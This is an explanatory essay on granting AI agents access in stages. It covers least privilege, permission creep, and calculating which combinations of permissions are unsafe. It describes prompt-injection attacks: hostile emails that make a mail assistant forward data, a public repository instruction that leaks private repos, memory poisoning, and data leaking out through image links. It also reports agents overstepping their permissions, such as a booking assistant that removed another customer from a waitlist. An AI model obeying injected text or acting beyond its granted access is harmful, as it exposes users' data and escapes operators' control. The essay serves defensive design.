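# Widening an AI system's access in stages, and detecting when it widens too fast

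## What limits an AI system has and how they come off

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by choosing and using tools, such as a file system, a mailbox or a database. Its operator, the person or organisation that runs it, decides what it may access. Operators usually start with narrow access and lift the limits one at a time as the agent proves useful, giving it more data and tools, requiring fewer approvals, and letting it run longer with nobody watching. Some operators plan these stages and ask for evidence before each one, while others let access grow without a plan. In both cases, each step can look reasonable even as the combined access becomes unsafe.

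OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a software-security organisation's list of security risks, describes an app that summarises a person's incoming email. The app needs a tool that can open the mailbox, and the tool needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the mail service accepts as proof that the tool may act. The developer picks a ready-made plugin that can send messages as well as read them, although the app doesn't need to send any. An attacker then emails the user a message telling the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it. Security researchers call this prompt injection, where an agent wrongly follows text in a web page, message or file as an instruction. If the assistant follows the instruction, the mail goes out, because the tool and the credential both allow sending.

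OWASP gives several fixes, each a different kind of limit. The developer can use a plugin that only reads mail, or request a token with a read-only scope (the range of operations the token allows), so that the mail service rejects attempts to send. Or the user can press "send" on every message themselves. A cap on how many messages the assistant may send per hour wouldn't prevent the leak, but would reduce its size.

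### The kinds of limit

Most limits on agents fall under seven headings. The settings below are illustrations for the mail assistant.

| Limit | A narrow setting | A wider one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data it may read | Today's messages in one mailbox | The whole archive and shared files |
| Things it may change | Nothing | Drafts, labels, deletions |
| Network reach | The mail service only | Any link inside a message |
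| Spending | None | Purchases up to a monthly sum |
| Length of unattended runs | One summary, then stop | Running all night |
| Human approval | The user approves every message | The user approves only new recipients |
| Filters on requests | Software blocks any message containing an account number | Software logs the message and lets it through |

Where the operator enforces a limit matters about as much as what the limit forbids. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and distinguishes six places for a check, from a guard next to the model to the service that holds the data. A check close to the model has good information about the task, but a tool call that takes another route can avoid it. A check at the data service is hard to get around, but it can often confirm only that a credential is valid. A sandbox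 (a sealed environment that restricts files, programs and network connections) can stop an agent from erasing a disk, but it can't determine whether the user wanted a particular email sent.

A written instruction to the model is weaker than any of these. Surapani and colleagues accept that training can make models propose fewer unauthorised actions, but argue that it only shifts probabilities, so the deciding check has to be outside the model. Microsoft likewise warned operators in guidance from July 2026 not to rely on the belief that "the agent will only do X" instead of a hard boundary.

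Approval settings and filters can also behave differently from their labels. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the call was marked in the browser's log as requiring no approval. An auditor who relied on the selected setting would have recorded a limit that was not fully enforced. OpenAI's ChatGPT erred towards caution, refusing the researchers' request to send an email whose wording resembled a prompt injection and citing safety checks. The researchers could not see inside either product, so they could only infer the mechanisms behind these results.

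### Capability, access and effective access

Capability is what a model could do if it had the means. Access is the means it actually has. The two change independently: an operator who swaps in a stronger model raises capability and leaves every permission as it was, while an operator who connects a payment tool to the same model does the reverse. This is why a token that seemed harmless with last year's model deserves a second look after an upgrade. (Older security writing uses the word differently. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that entitles its holder to use some object, which is closer to a credential.)

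In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gave the name "capability control" to methods that restrict what an AI system can do. The EA Forum's definition includes boxing, incentive methods, stunting and tripwires. Bostrom contrasted capability control with motivation selection, which tries to shape what the system wants.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define a permission as one authorised operation on one resource, such as reading one set of customer records. A grant is a decision that confers one or more permissions. Effective access, which they call effective authority, is everything the agent can cause to happen, directly or through any credential or tool server it can reach.

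The gap between a grant and effective access can be very large. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. A user asks the assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. If the user logged in with an older type of token that has a broad scope, the assistant gets about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. For someone with 25 repositories, that is about 1,000 pairings of tool and repository, when the task needs two. The user made one grant and probably thought of it as "letting the assistant see my issues". Parkinson and colleagues also cite a report that a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

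An agent's effective access also depends on the other agents it communicates with. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) treats any configured channel between two agents as two-way, even if one only hands out work to the other, because the reply can carry an injected instruction back. Ordinary services can also let an agent do more than expected. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), a government cyber security agency, discussed a news report about an assistant that booked gym classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't approved and the agent couldn't undo. ASD reasonably treated the case as one of misaligned goals and unintended behaviour, but it was also a case of access, since the booking system let the agent do it. I doubt anyone setting up a gym assistant would have listed removing other customers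 from waiting lists among its permissions.

### Least privilege

The standard answer to excess access is least privilege, the principle that an agent should hold only the permissions its present task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder stated it in 1975 for programs and users in general. Organisations settled for giving permissions to roles, such as "accountant" or "support staff", because nobody could set up a person's access afresh for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle, since an agent's task arrives as text and software can work out the permissions when someone assigns it.

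That is promising, but working out which permissions a task needs can go wrong. Surapani and colleagues point out that a task doesn't always divide cleanly into permissions, and that a manipulated prompt can ask for more than the user intended. They also want operators to apply the principle at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool it picked, which recipient or file or amount it names, how much data comes back, and what it passes to any helper agent. For example, a mail assistant with only one tool can still write to the wrong recipient.

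In practice, systems often hold more permissions than they need. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows (mostly automated scripts) held more than they needed. These figures describe cloud systems generally, so they are weak evidence about agents. In a more direct test across 544 scenarios, 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time when a less privileged one would have done the job. An operator therefore can't count on an agent to leave spare permissions unused. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), fine-grained permission control remains uncommon in agent software, and users tend to grant too much access.

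### Two ways the limits come off

An organisation can remove limits deliberately by following a staged plan. Each stage is a defined level of access, with stated conditions for moving up and for moving back. The mail assistant might summarise for a month, then draft replies, then send them to colleagues only, and return to drafting if it ever writes to the wrong person. Governments now recommend a similar approach. In May 2026 ASD and its international partners advised organisations to deploy agents incrementally and limit them to low-risk tasks. ASIS International quotes the same guidance as reasoning that the combined risks become harder to predict, observe and contain as organisations grant agents more authority. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the further advice that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures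 mature. This advice is sensible, but it does not measure how staged deployments turn out.

The other way is permission creep, the build-up of permissions through many small grants that nobody withdraws. It often begins when a team lends an agent an existing account or key for a pilot, to show that the agent works. When the pilot succeeds, the agent goes into production with the original token still active, as a JumpCloud executive describes in ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation*. JumpCloud has a commercial interest in the subject, but Microsoft describes the same habit, with teams granting Owner or Admin rights to unblock a pilot and never reducing them. OWASP also mentions plugins that developers tried, dropped in favour of something better, and left available to the agent.

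An agent can gain access faster by inheriting it than through a series of grants. If it runs on its user's credentials, it starts with everything the user can reach, including things the user has forgotten about. In Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months*, Michael Scott, security chief at the data company Immuta, says that agents may use such access to reach resources the user never meant to involve. He considers this a different problem from the gradual growth of employees' permissions, since one agent may act for several people with different access and may create further agents. An agent may also keep its creator's permissions after that person has moved to another job.

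Access can also widen when a team reuses an agent's identity for a new job. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so it adds write access to the same identity, usually more than the fix requires. The first job now runs with the second job's permissions. If several agents share one secret key, withdrawing access also becomes slow and incomplete, and the logs no longer show which agent did what.

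The smallest step is an application asking for one more scope. An assistant that reads a calendar asks for access to email, then files, then payments, each time with a plausible reason. Surapani and colleagues call the general pattern tool-set drift and note that it can happen without any change to the agent's code, because the supplier of a connected tool can change what the tool offers. They recommend requiring fresh approval for any new tool or changed tool description.

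Creep can also happen within a single task. *CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as access that stays reachable after its last justified use. For example, an agent might read a file, change a setting and then send a message. If it can still read the file and change the setting while it sends the message, it holds two leftover permissions, even though every action it took was within the rules. Some products make leftover permissions hard to remove. Michael and Roesner found that once a user had given Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, access to a folder, the app offered no way to withdraw it. New sessions started without earlier permissions, but old sessions kept theirs if the user reopened them.

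A staged plan and a year of unplanned additions could give an AI system the same permissions, but only under the plan would someone have examined them together. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks low-risk alone, but together they permit actions that nobody authorised as a whole. Some sets of permissions are forbidden combinations, which no agent should hold at once.

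### Why operators widen access at all

An agent with narrow access fails at useful work. In the GitHub example, a read-only token for one repository would have prevented the attack. But the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. The operator can grant more access in advance, or the agent can stop and ask each time. Asking each time causes approval fatigue, where people pay less attention because they face many routine requests. Surapani and colleagues observe that agents are valuable because they can carry out tasks flexibly, and that this tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start.

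Refusing to widen an AI system's access also creates a security risk. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance drives people to set up agents in secret, on borrowed keys, where the organisation can't list or limit them. Never widening access is therefore a poor default, even for a cautious operator. Meanwhile, the pressure seems to be towards removing limits. In JumpCloud's survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States, a quarter of organisations required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40% six months earlier. These are the vendor's own figures and shouldn't carry much weight alone, but they show a rapid fall in required review.

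Speed alone isn't evidence that something has gone wrong. An operator who makes ten grants of access in a month and tests each one may be better justified than one who makes two and examines neither. Judging whether access is widening too fast therefore requires a standard to measure the pace against.

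## Listing what the system can reach and which permissions are unsafe together

Before an operator can judge how fast an agent's access is growing, someone has to list in writing what the agent can reach, then check which of those permissions are dangerous to hold together.

Suppose a shop puts an AI assistant on its support desk. In week 0, the assistant reads the shop's help articles and incoming emails, and suggests replies to a staff member, who decides what to send. In week 2, the shop lets it read customer records, because otherwise it can't tell which product a customer owns. In week 4, the shop lets it read order histories, because many customers write to ask where their parcel is. In week 6, the shop lets it send email itself, because staff have been sending nearly all of its drafts unchanged. Each of these permissions is ordinary, but after the last one is granted, a stranger can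 use the assistant to steal customers' data.

### Making the inventory

The inventory has six lists, and people tend to forget some entries on each.

| List | What to write down | What people often leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identities | Every account and role the agent acts under | The login of the user who started it; groups the account belongs to |
| Credentials | Every password, key and token, with its scope and expiry date | Keys in configuration files on the same machine |
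| Tools | Every operation each tool offers | Abandoned plugins; tools that can run any command |
| Data | Everything the agent can read, who can write to it, and how harmful a leak would be | The agent's own memory; old shared folders |
| Outbound channels | Every way for information to leave | Web addresses the agent can open; images in its replies |
| Other agents | Agents it exchanges messages with, and agents that read what it writes | Shared queues and ticket notes |

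It helps to list the organisation's systems before looking at the agent. Christophe Parisel's *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* recommends cataloguing resources and the possible actions on each, regardless of which permissions any agent currently has. An operator who starts from the agent's settings page will mostly copy what it lists. Chu's *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) supplies a template for an "agent bill of materials", a machine-readable list of an agent's parts, and a program that checks whether a list follows the format. The fixed format lets software compare this month's inventory with last month's.

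The data list needs to record who can write to each source because of prompt injection. Anyone with an email address can write to the support assistant, and *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) treats a mailbox as an ideal source of untrusted text for this reason. An agent's memory can also become untrusted. Chu describes attacks in which a document from a routine web search corrupts an agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later.

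Outbound channels are harder to list because many don't look like channels. Willison points out that any tool that can make a web request can carry stolen information, including one that only loads an image or shows the user a link. An agent can put a customer's phone number in the image's web address, and whoever runs the server at that address can read the number in its log. If the staff screen in the shop loaded images inside suggested replies, the assistant would have had an outbound channel from week 0, when it had no permission to send anything. The rest of the example assumes the screen shows plain text.

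Once the lists exist, the operator should compare declared access with effective access. Declared access is what the request form, settings page or tool description lists. Effective access is what the system can actually do, and someone has to test to find it. They can ask the service that issued a token for its actual scope, log in under the agent's account and see what opens, or try an operation that should fail on a dummy record. Michael and Roesner's test of Claude showed that settings pages aren't enough. Where declared and effective access differ, the operator can remove the extra access or add it to the declared list and review it like any other grant.

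An agent can also have momentary access that leaves no trace in the permission records. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes an "indirect" read, in which one program reads a file through a second program that holds the right to it. In the paper's model, the system enters the read right for the first program and immediately deletes it, so the records are the same before and after. An agent that asks a reporting tool to run a query gets data in much the same way, so the inventory has to cover what each tool can fetch on the agent's behalf.

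An inventory goes out of date quickly. Parisel recommends rerunning the analysis whenever permissions, resources or approval steps change. An updated tool description should also prompt a rerun.

### Why reviewing one grant at a time fails

In the shop, the mail administrator gave the support assistant permission to read mail in week 0 and to send it in week 6. The owner of the customer database approved access to customer records, and the warehouse team approved access to the order history. Each asked whether the assistant had a good reason to use their system, and it did. By week 6, the mail administrator may not have known that the assistant could also read customer records.

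More careful approvers wouldn't have helped much if each had still looked at only one permission. In a survey of 116 papers, Chu attributes the harm in many attacks on agents to combinations of authorised actions rather than to any single action. An approver who checks "send mail" on its own will see no danger in it, because support desks routinely send mail.

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two sets of permissions can each be safe while their union is unsafe. In the proof's example, a single rule leads to a forbidden result only when two permissions are both present, so someone who checks either permission alone finds nothing wrong. If every rule had a single precondition, separate reviews would be enough, because anything that followed from the combined set would already follow from one of its members.

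Spera concedes that the phenomenon isn't new. Logicians knew in the 1970s that rules with joint conditions behave this way, and security researchers have studied for decades how combined privileges let an attacker escalate. He adds a way to apply the idea to agents, so that an operator can calculate which combinations are unsafe. The operator has to specify at least one forbidden result for the calculation to check.

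### The three-property rule

The best-known unsafe combination leaves an agent open to data theft through prompt injection. Willison, the programmer who coined that term, warned in June 2025 against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A language model receives its instructions and the text it is working on as one sequence, and it can't reliably distinguish its operator's words from the rest. Instructions planted in the untrusted content can therefore cause an agent with all three permissions to send private data to an attacker.

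Willison lists 17 products and features from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Slack and others that attacks of this kind had affected by June 2025. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel that let the data out. This fix is less dependable when an operator combines tools from several vendors, because no vendor controls the whole set. Willison also distrusts products that claim to filter out, say, 95% of attacks. By the standards of web security that rate is a failure, because an attacker can keep rewording the message until one version gets through.

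Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the warning into a design rule. Within one session, meaning a run that begins with none of the text from earlier runs, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Willison's version covered only external communication, while Meta's also includes actions such as deleting a file or placing an order. Under Meta's rule, an agent whose task needs all three properties in one session shouldn't run autonomously, and a human or some other reliable check should supervise it.

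Counting how many of the properties are still missing gives the assistant's distance from the forbidden combination.

| Week | New permission | Untrusted input | Sensitive data | Outward channel | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Read help articles and incoming mail | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| 2 | Read customer records | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
| 4 | Read order history | Yes | Yes | No | 1 |
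| 6 | Send mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

In week 5, a stranger could have emailed the shop with a hidden instruction to look up another customer and send the details to an outside address. The worst likely result was a strange draft on a staff member's screen. In week 7, the same email can cause the system to send the details without anyone at the shop seeing it happen.

The distances depend on how the shop labels its data. In the table, an incoming email counts as untrusted but not as sensitive. This assumes that the assistant sees one message per session and that the sender already knows its contents. If the assistant could search the whole mailbox, it would have access to other people's correspondence from the start, and its distance in week 0 would be 1. An operator should write such assumptions next to the number, because a later change, such as adding a search function, can make them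 false.

A single grant can also supply all three properties. Willison notes that GitHub's connector for AI agents combined them, so adding it took an agent from a distance of 3 to 0.

Meta describes three ways to break the combination in a similar case, an assistant that manages a personal inbox. The assistant could accept mail only from trusted senders, or work without access to private data. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. Most of these don't suit a support desk, which has to read strangers' mail and look up their orders. Restricting the assistant to replies wouldn't be enough, because the person who wrote in may be the attacker. The shop would also have to restrict the lookup, so that an email from a verified customer opens only that customer's records. Otherwise a person has to read each draft, an arrangement the shop gave up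 in week 6.

An agent with only two of the properties in Meta's rule may still be unsafe. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change state can cause harm even without access to private data. For example, an agent that reads public bug reports and can delete code could follow an instruction in a report to delete the wrong code. He regretted that an exception for this pair would make Meta's rule less simple, but an operator doesn't need a simple rule and can forbid this pair too. Meta doesn't claim that its rule is sufficient. It lists risks that the rule doesn't cover, including agents' mistakes, excessive privileges, and users who confirm a warning without reading it.

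Counting the three properties within only one session can also miss risks. Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently switching off external communication before it opens internal systems. This works because the agent can't send anything out after the switch. Starting a fresh session is less reliable if the agent has a memory that lasts between sessions. Chu cites an attack that planted entries in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with a 98.2% success rate. Such an agent could read a stranger's text in one session and act on it in a later one, with customer records open. Where memory connects sessions, the operator should count the three properties across all of them.

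### Calculating what a set of permissions leads to

Most organisations need more than one rule. A company might forbid one agent from both creating a supplier and approving payments to it, and also from both changing a program and deleting the log of changes. Spera's model handles any number of such rules at once. It has a list of items, some that the operator can grant and others that are results. (Spera calls all of them "capabilities", which is broader than the word's usual meaning in this field.) Each rule has a set of preconditions S and a set of effects T, which follow only if every item in S is present.

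The closure of a set of permissions is everything that follows from it under the rules. To compute it, start with the permissions the agent holds, A, and repeat one step until nothing changes:

C₀ = A

Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ together with the effects T of every rule whose preconditions S all lie in Cᵢ

The process has to stop, because each round either adds an item from a finite list or changes nothing. A set of permissions is safe if its closure contains no forbidden result. For the support assistant, five rules are enough:

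- Reading incoming mail → strangers can give the assistant instructions.
- Reading customer records → the assistant holds sensitive data.
- Reading order history → the assistant holds sensitive data.
- Sending mail → the assistant can pass information out.
- Strangers can give instructions, *and* the assistant holds sensitive data, *and* it can pass information out → a stranger can obtain customer data (forbidden).

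In week 4, the first round adds that strangers can give the assistant instructions and that it holds sensitive data. The second round adds nothing because one of the last rule's preconditions is still unmet, so the set is safe. In week 6, the first round also adds that the assistant can pass information out. The second round adds the forbidden result, and the third adds nothing.

A system can reach many capabilities from a few permissions. In Spera's example, a travel assistant starts with two items, understanding a request and reading a user's profile. After five rounds, the closure contains all twelve items in the model, including booking flights and selling a discounted package. The package becomes available only once the flight, hotel and insurance are all in place.

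#### Minimal unsafe sets

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one permission is removed. The permissions the shop granted include two such sets. One is reading incoming mail, reading customer records and sending mail. The other is reading incoming mail, reading order history and sending mail.

These sets show that the grant in week 4 created a second route to the same theft. The distance stayed at 1, so it didn't reveal the added risk. If the shop discovers the problem in week 7 and withdraws access to customer records, the assistant can still leak order histories. Withdrawing permission to send mail would block both routes.

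The number of minimal unsafe sets grows quickly. An agent with 5 sources of untrusted text, 8 sensitive databases and 3 outward channels has 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 of them under the three-property rule alone, so it makes sense to store the rules and labels and generate the sets from them with software.

One can check whether a set of permissions is a minimal unsafe set by computing its closure to confirm that the set is unsafe, then removing each member in turn and computing the closure again to confirm that the rest is safe. A set of ten permissions needs only eleven closure calculations, each of them fast, so Spera's statement that this check is intractable in general ("coNP-complete") can't be right given his own definitions. Listing every minimal unsafe set in a large system, however, can become unmanageable.

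#### Permissions one step away

Spera defines the "acquisition distance" to a result as the smallest number of additional items that would bring the result into the closure. As written, his formula allows the forbidden result itself to be one of the additions, which would make every distance 0 or 1. Limiting the additions to permissions the operator can grant fixes this and gives the distances 2, 1, 1 and 0 in the table.

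The most useful output for an operator is the list of permissions at distance 1. To produce it, take each permission the agent doesn't hold, add it to the current set, and recompute the closure. If a forbidden result appears, that permission is one step away. For the support assistant in week 2, the list would include sending mail, opening arbitrary web addresses and posting on a public forum. The mail administrator could then have seen in week 6 that this routine request was the one that completed a forbidden combination. (Spera's "near-miss frontier" is a related list, but his safety version leaves out the items that lead to a forbidden result, because he wanted to identify what an agent could safely acquire next. An operator looking for danger wants the ones he leaves out.)

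The operator has to update this list with each new grant. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) rewrites the model in Datalog, a simple language for database rules. Existing database methods can then update the results without starting again, and the computation needed depends on how much changed. This hardly matters for one assistant with a few dozen permissions, but it could for a company with thousands of agents.

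Counting steps treats all permissions as equal, even though sending an email is different from transferring money. An operator can weight permissions differently when deciding how much access to give an agent.

### How far to trust the model

Spera measured how often joint dependencies occur in 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks in which agents use several tools. He counted a run if some step needed the results of two or more other tools at the same time. This was true of 42.6% of the runs (95% confidence interval 39.4% to 45.8%), with rates of 47.4% in ToolBench and 36.5% in TaskBench.

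Most of these joint dependencies are harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so we can infer little from the figure about how often dangerous combinations occur in real companies. But it is evidence that joint rules aren't rare. A reviewer who considers only what each permission leads to on its own would misdescribe a large share of ordinary agent tasks.

Spera acknowledges weaknesses in the measurement. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in ToolBench, and human annotators checked only a 10% sample. The same team processed both datasets. He planned to repeat the test on two more benchmarks with independent labels, but the paper lists those results as pending. He also has a commercial interest, since he works for Minerva CQ and a provisional patent covers the methods.

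Gradual widening is dangerous because a permission can add more when the system already holds others, so the same grant can be harmless in week 0 and serious in week 6. In Spera's three-item example, adding the second permission to an empty set gains one item, while adding it to a set that already holds the first permission gains two, the permission and the forbidden result. This contradicts another of the paper's claims, that acquiring permissions brings diminishing returns, which Spera uses to support a shortcut for choosing which to acquire. The closure calculation doesn't depend on this claim.

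The bigger limitation for an operator is that someone has to know the rules beforehand. If nobody has written down that loading an image can carry data out, the calculation will return "safe" for an agent that can leak everything it reads. Spera leaves open the problem of how to learn the rules from logs of agents' behaviour. In the meantime, an operator can start with the three-property rule, add the separations of duty that the organisation already applies to its staff, and add a rule after each incident or near miss. The rules also need to be reviewed after a model upgrade, as old tokens do.

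An operator who writes too many rules will block useful work, but people complain about that, so the error gets noticed. A missing rule usually stays hidden until someone exploits it.

### Agents that influence one another

Suppose the shop also has a billing agent that reads the notes on support tickets and emails invoices to customers. The support assistant has been able to write ticket notes from the beginning, but nobody thought this permission worth listing. In week 2 the assistant still can't send mail, but a stranger's email could make it copy a customer's details into a note, along with an instruction that the billing agent follows when it reads the note. The assistant's distance is therefore already 0, four weeks before it gets permission to send mail.

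Parisel extends the analysis to such cases. In his model, one agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, such as a shared file or queue. If two agents can exchange messages, each can influence the other. An agent's "effective autonomy" includes its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through a chain of others. The shop's operator should therefore run the closure on the combined permissions of the support assistant and the billing agent.

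This deliberately assumes the worst. A path from one agent to another doesn't prove that an instruction could pass along it intact, or that the second agent would obey it. In a large company, almost every agent may be able to influence almost every other through some shared document, in which case the check would flag everything. Parisel therefore ignores influence below a threshold that the security team chooses. He measures influence by multiplying the distance between the two agents' resources in the organisation chart by a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. In his invented company, before adjusting for sensitivity, the distance is 1/128 between two resources inside one finance team, 1/8 between Finance and Engineering, and 1/2 between resources on opposite sides of the company. With the threshold at the boundary between Finance and Engineering, the check considers only influence that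 spans at least that much of the company.

Such a threshold may be reasonable for finding agents that connect distant departments, but it's a poor fit for the three-property rule. The shop's support assistant and billing agent could both belong to customer service. Their distance would then fall below the threshold, and the analysis would miss the leak through the ticket notes. The distance also ignores what an agent does to a resource. Parisel acknowledges that his measure assigns zero distance between reading a file and deleting it. To guard against data theft, an operator should follow every path from untrusted text to an outward channel, however short.

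Parisel's treatment of approvals is more convincing. In one of his cases, an agent requests a software release, and a second agent reads evidence from a queue and decides whether to allow it. The requesting agent also writes to that queue. Neither agent exceeds its own limit, and a reviewer checking permissions one at a time would see a requester that can write reports and an approver that can approve releases. Parisel's check flags the pair because the requester can influence the decision on its own request. It also flags the opposite arrangement, in which an agent that can approve access also influences the agent that will use it.

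The model leaves out time, conditional approval and delays in withdrawing a permission, so it can overstate or understate the risk. It also relies on invented examples, and nobody has yet measured how many of its warnings would matter in a real company. It does give a clear procedure for the last of the six lists, which is to find out, for every place the agent can write, which other agents read it and then what those agents can do.

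### What no general check can decide

All these calculations assume that the operator can list every agent, permission and rule in advance. Harrison and colleagues studied what happens when the list can change. They represented permissions as a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell holds the rights that one user or program has to one object, such as the right to read it or own it. Commands change the table if certain rights are present. For example, a command might let the owner of a file give another user the right to read it. Commands can also delete rights, and create or destroy users and objects.

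Their safety question was whether, from a given starting table, any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that didn't have it before. They proved that the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every possible system. The proof shows that the table and its commands can imitate any computer program, with the right leaking only if that program finishes. A general test for leaks would therefore also determine whether any given program finishes, which no test can do.

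Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected two errors in the 1976 paper, one in a proof about a restricted class of systems and the other in an argument connecting two versions of the safety question. The main result stands, and they showed that it also holds for narrower questions, including whether a particular user can ever gain a particular right to a particular object, which is closer to what an operator wants to know.

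Harrison and colleagues stress that this result doesn't prevent anyone from proving that a particular system is safe, or from finding a method that works for a whole class of systems. They gave such a method for systems in which each command makes only a single change, though they admitted that such systems weren't very realistic. According to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in the same year for which a program can decide safety, and doing so takes time proportional to the system's size.

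Spera's closure always gives an answer because it works with a fixed list of items and its rules only ever add to what the agent has. An agent that can create accounts, issue tokens or start helper agents doesn't have a fixed list, because it adds rows to the table while it works. If nothing can create new users or objects, the table has a finite number of possible states, and a program could in principle examine all of them. The operator therefore has a practical reason to treat the power to create identities or hand out permissions as a serious permission in itself, and to withhold or cap it where possible. If an agent needs that power, the operator should rerun the inventory and the closure whenever the agent creates something, before the new account or helper receives any permissions.

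## Setting the evidence required before each wider stage

An operator can use the closure calculation to identify which permissions are dangerous to add, but judging how well an agent will use a permission that passes the check takes evidence from tests and past work. The operator should decide how much evidence is enough before anyone asks for the wider access, because it's tempting to accept whatever evidence exists once a popular pilot is waiting for approval.

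Suppose the shop from the previous section noticed its mistake in week 7 and took away the assistant's permission to send email. It now wants to give part of that permission back. Many customers only ask where their parcel is, and the shop would like the assistant to answer them without a staff member reading every reply.

### Writing a stage down

The shop can describe the new stage on one page.

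| Part of the stage | What the shop writes |
| --- | --- |
| Access added | The assistant may send replies about deliveries, only to the verified customer who wrote in, and at most 50 a day. Its lookup opens only that customer's records, and it can no longer write ticket notes. |
| Tests passed | The closure contains no forbidden result. On dummy accounts, attempts to write to someone else or open someone else's record fail. Staff have read 3,000 replies that the assistant prepared but didn't send, and none contained another customer's data. |
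| Monitoring already working | Software logs every reply with the records behind it, and alerts the duty manager if they belong to a different customer. The shop has set off the alert on purpose and timed the response. |
| Decider | The head of customer service, by name, after the security lead has checked the test results. |
| Conditions for moving back | A reply with another customer's data, an alert that nobody resolves within 30 minutes, a failure of the log, or a change of model or tools. Any of these returns the assistant to drafting. |

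The description of the access should use terms that software can enforce. A mail server can check the recipient and count the messages, but it can't determine whether a reply is "about deliveries". The shop needs a separate filter for that, and it should test the filter too, because the filter will make mistakes.

Monitoring has to work before the stage begins, because a lack of alerts could mean either that the agent is behaving well or that the monitoring is broken. Monitoring also costs money. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI's expanded monitoring in 2026 used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. An operator who doesn't budget for this cost will be tempted to switch the monitoring off later.

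The person named to decide should be able to refuse, and ideally their own results shouldn't depend on the savings the assistant produces. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies in five countries, advises that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. It also recommends mechanisms that stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones by itself.

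The conditions for moving back work best if doubt is enough to trigger them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes such a rule at OpenAI, where the company halts the process that caused a security alert if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the shop required proof of a leak before moving back, the assistant would keep sending mail throughout the investigation.

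A change of model or tools belongs on the list because it can invalidate the original tests. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an organisation that gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only at the start. An attacker later compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The original review is out of date, but nothing requires anyone to repeat it.

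### One kind of access at a time, or several

The shop also wants the assistant to issue refunds of up to £20 and to work overnight. Suppose the shop adds sending, refunds and night work at the same time, and complaints rise the following week. The cause could be any one of the changes, any pair of them, or all three together, which makes seven possible explanations. With n simultaneous changes there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible explanations, so five changes would give 31.

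If the shop adds the changes three weeks apart and complaints rise when refunds begin, refunds are the likely cause. They may be causing the problem alone or in combination with sending, but withdrawing them should stop it either way. Permissions can still interact when an operator adds them separately, but each interaction is much easier to find because it first becomes possible when the operator adds the last permission involved.

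This reasoning is less reliable for delayed failures. As the previous section described, a document can corrupt an agent's memory weeks before the effect appears, and by then the shop may have moved to another stage. The Australian Signals Directorate also warns that agents can act differently on identical prompts, and that scattered logs can make it hard to tell which component caused an error. The shop should therefore keep the model version, instructions and connected tools fixed during a stage, so that a supplier's update doesn't introduce a second, unplanned change.

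Separate stages take nine weeks in this case instead of three. Running two copies of the assistant at the same time, one with refunds and the other with night work, can save some of that time, but each copy handles only part of the mail, so evidence about each builds up more slowly. The combination of refunds and night work still needs its own trial.

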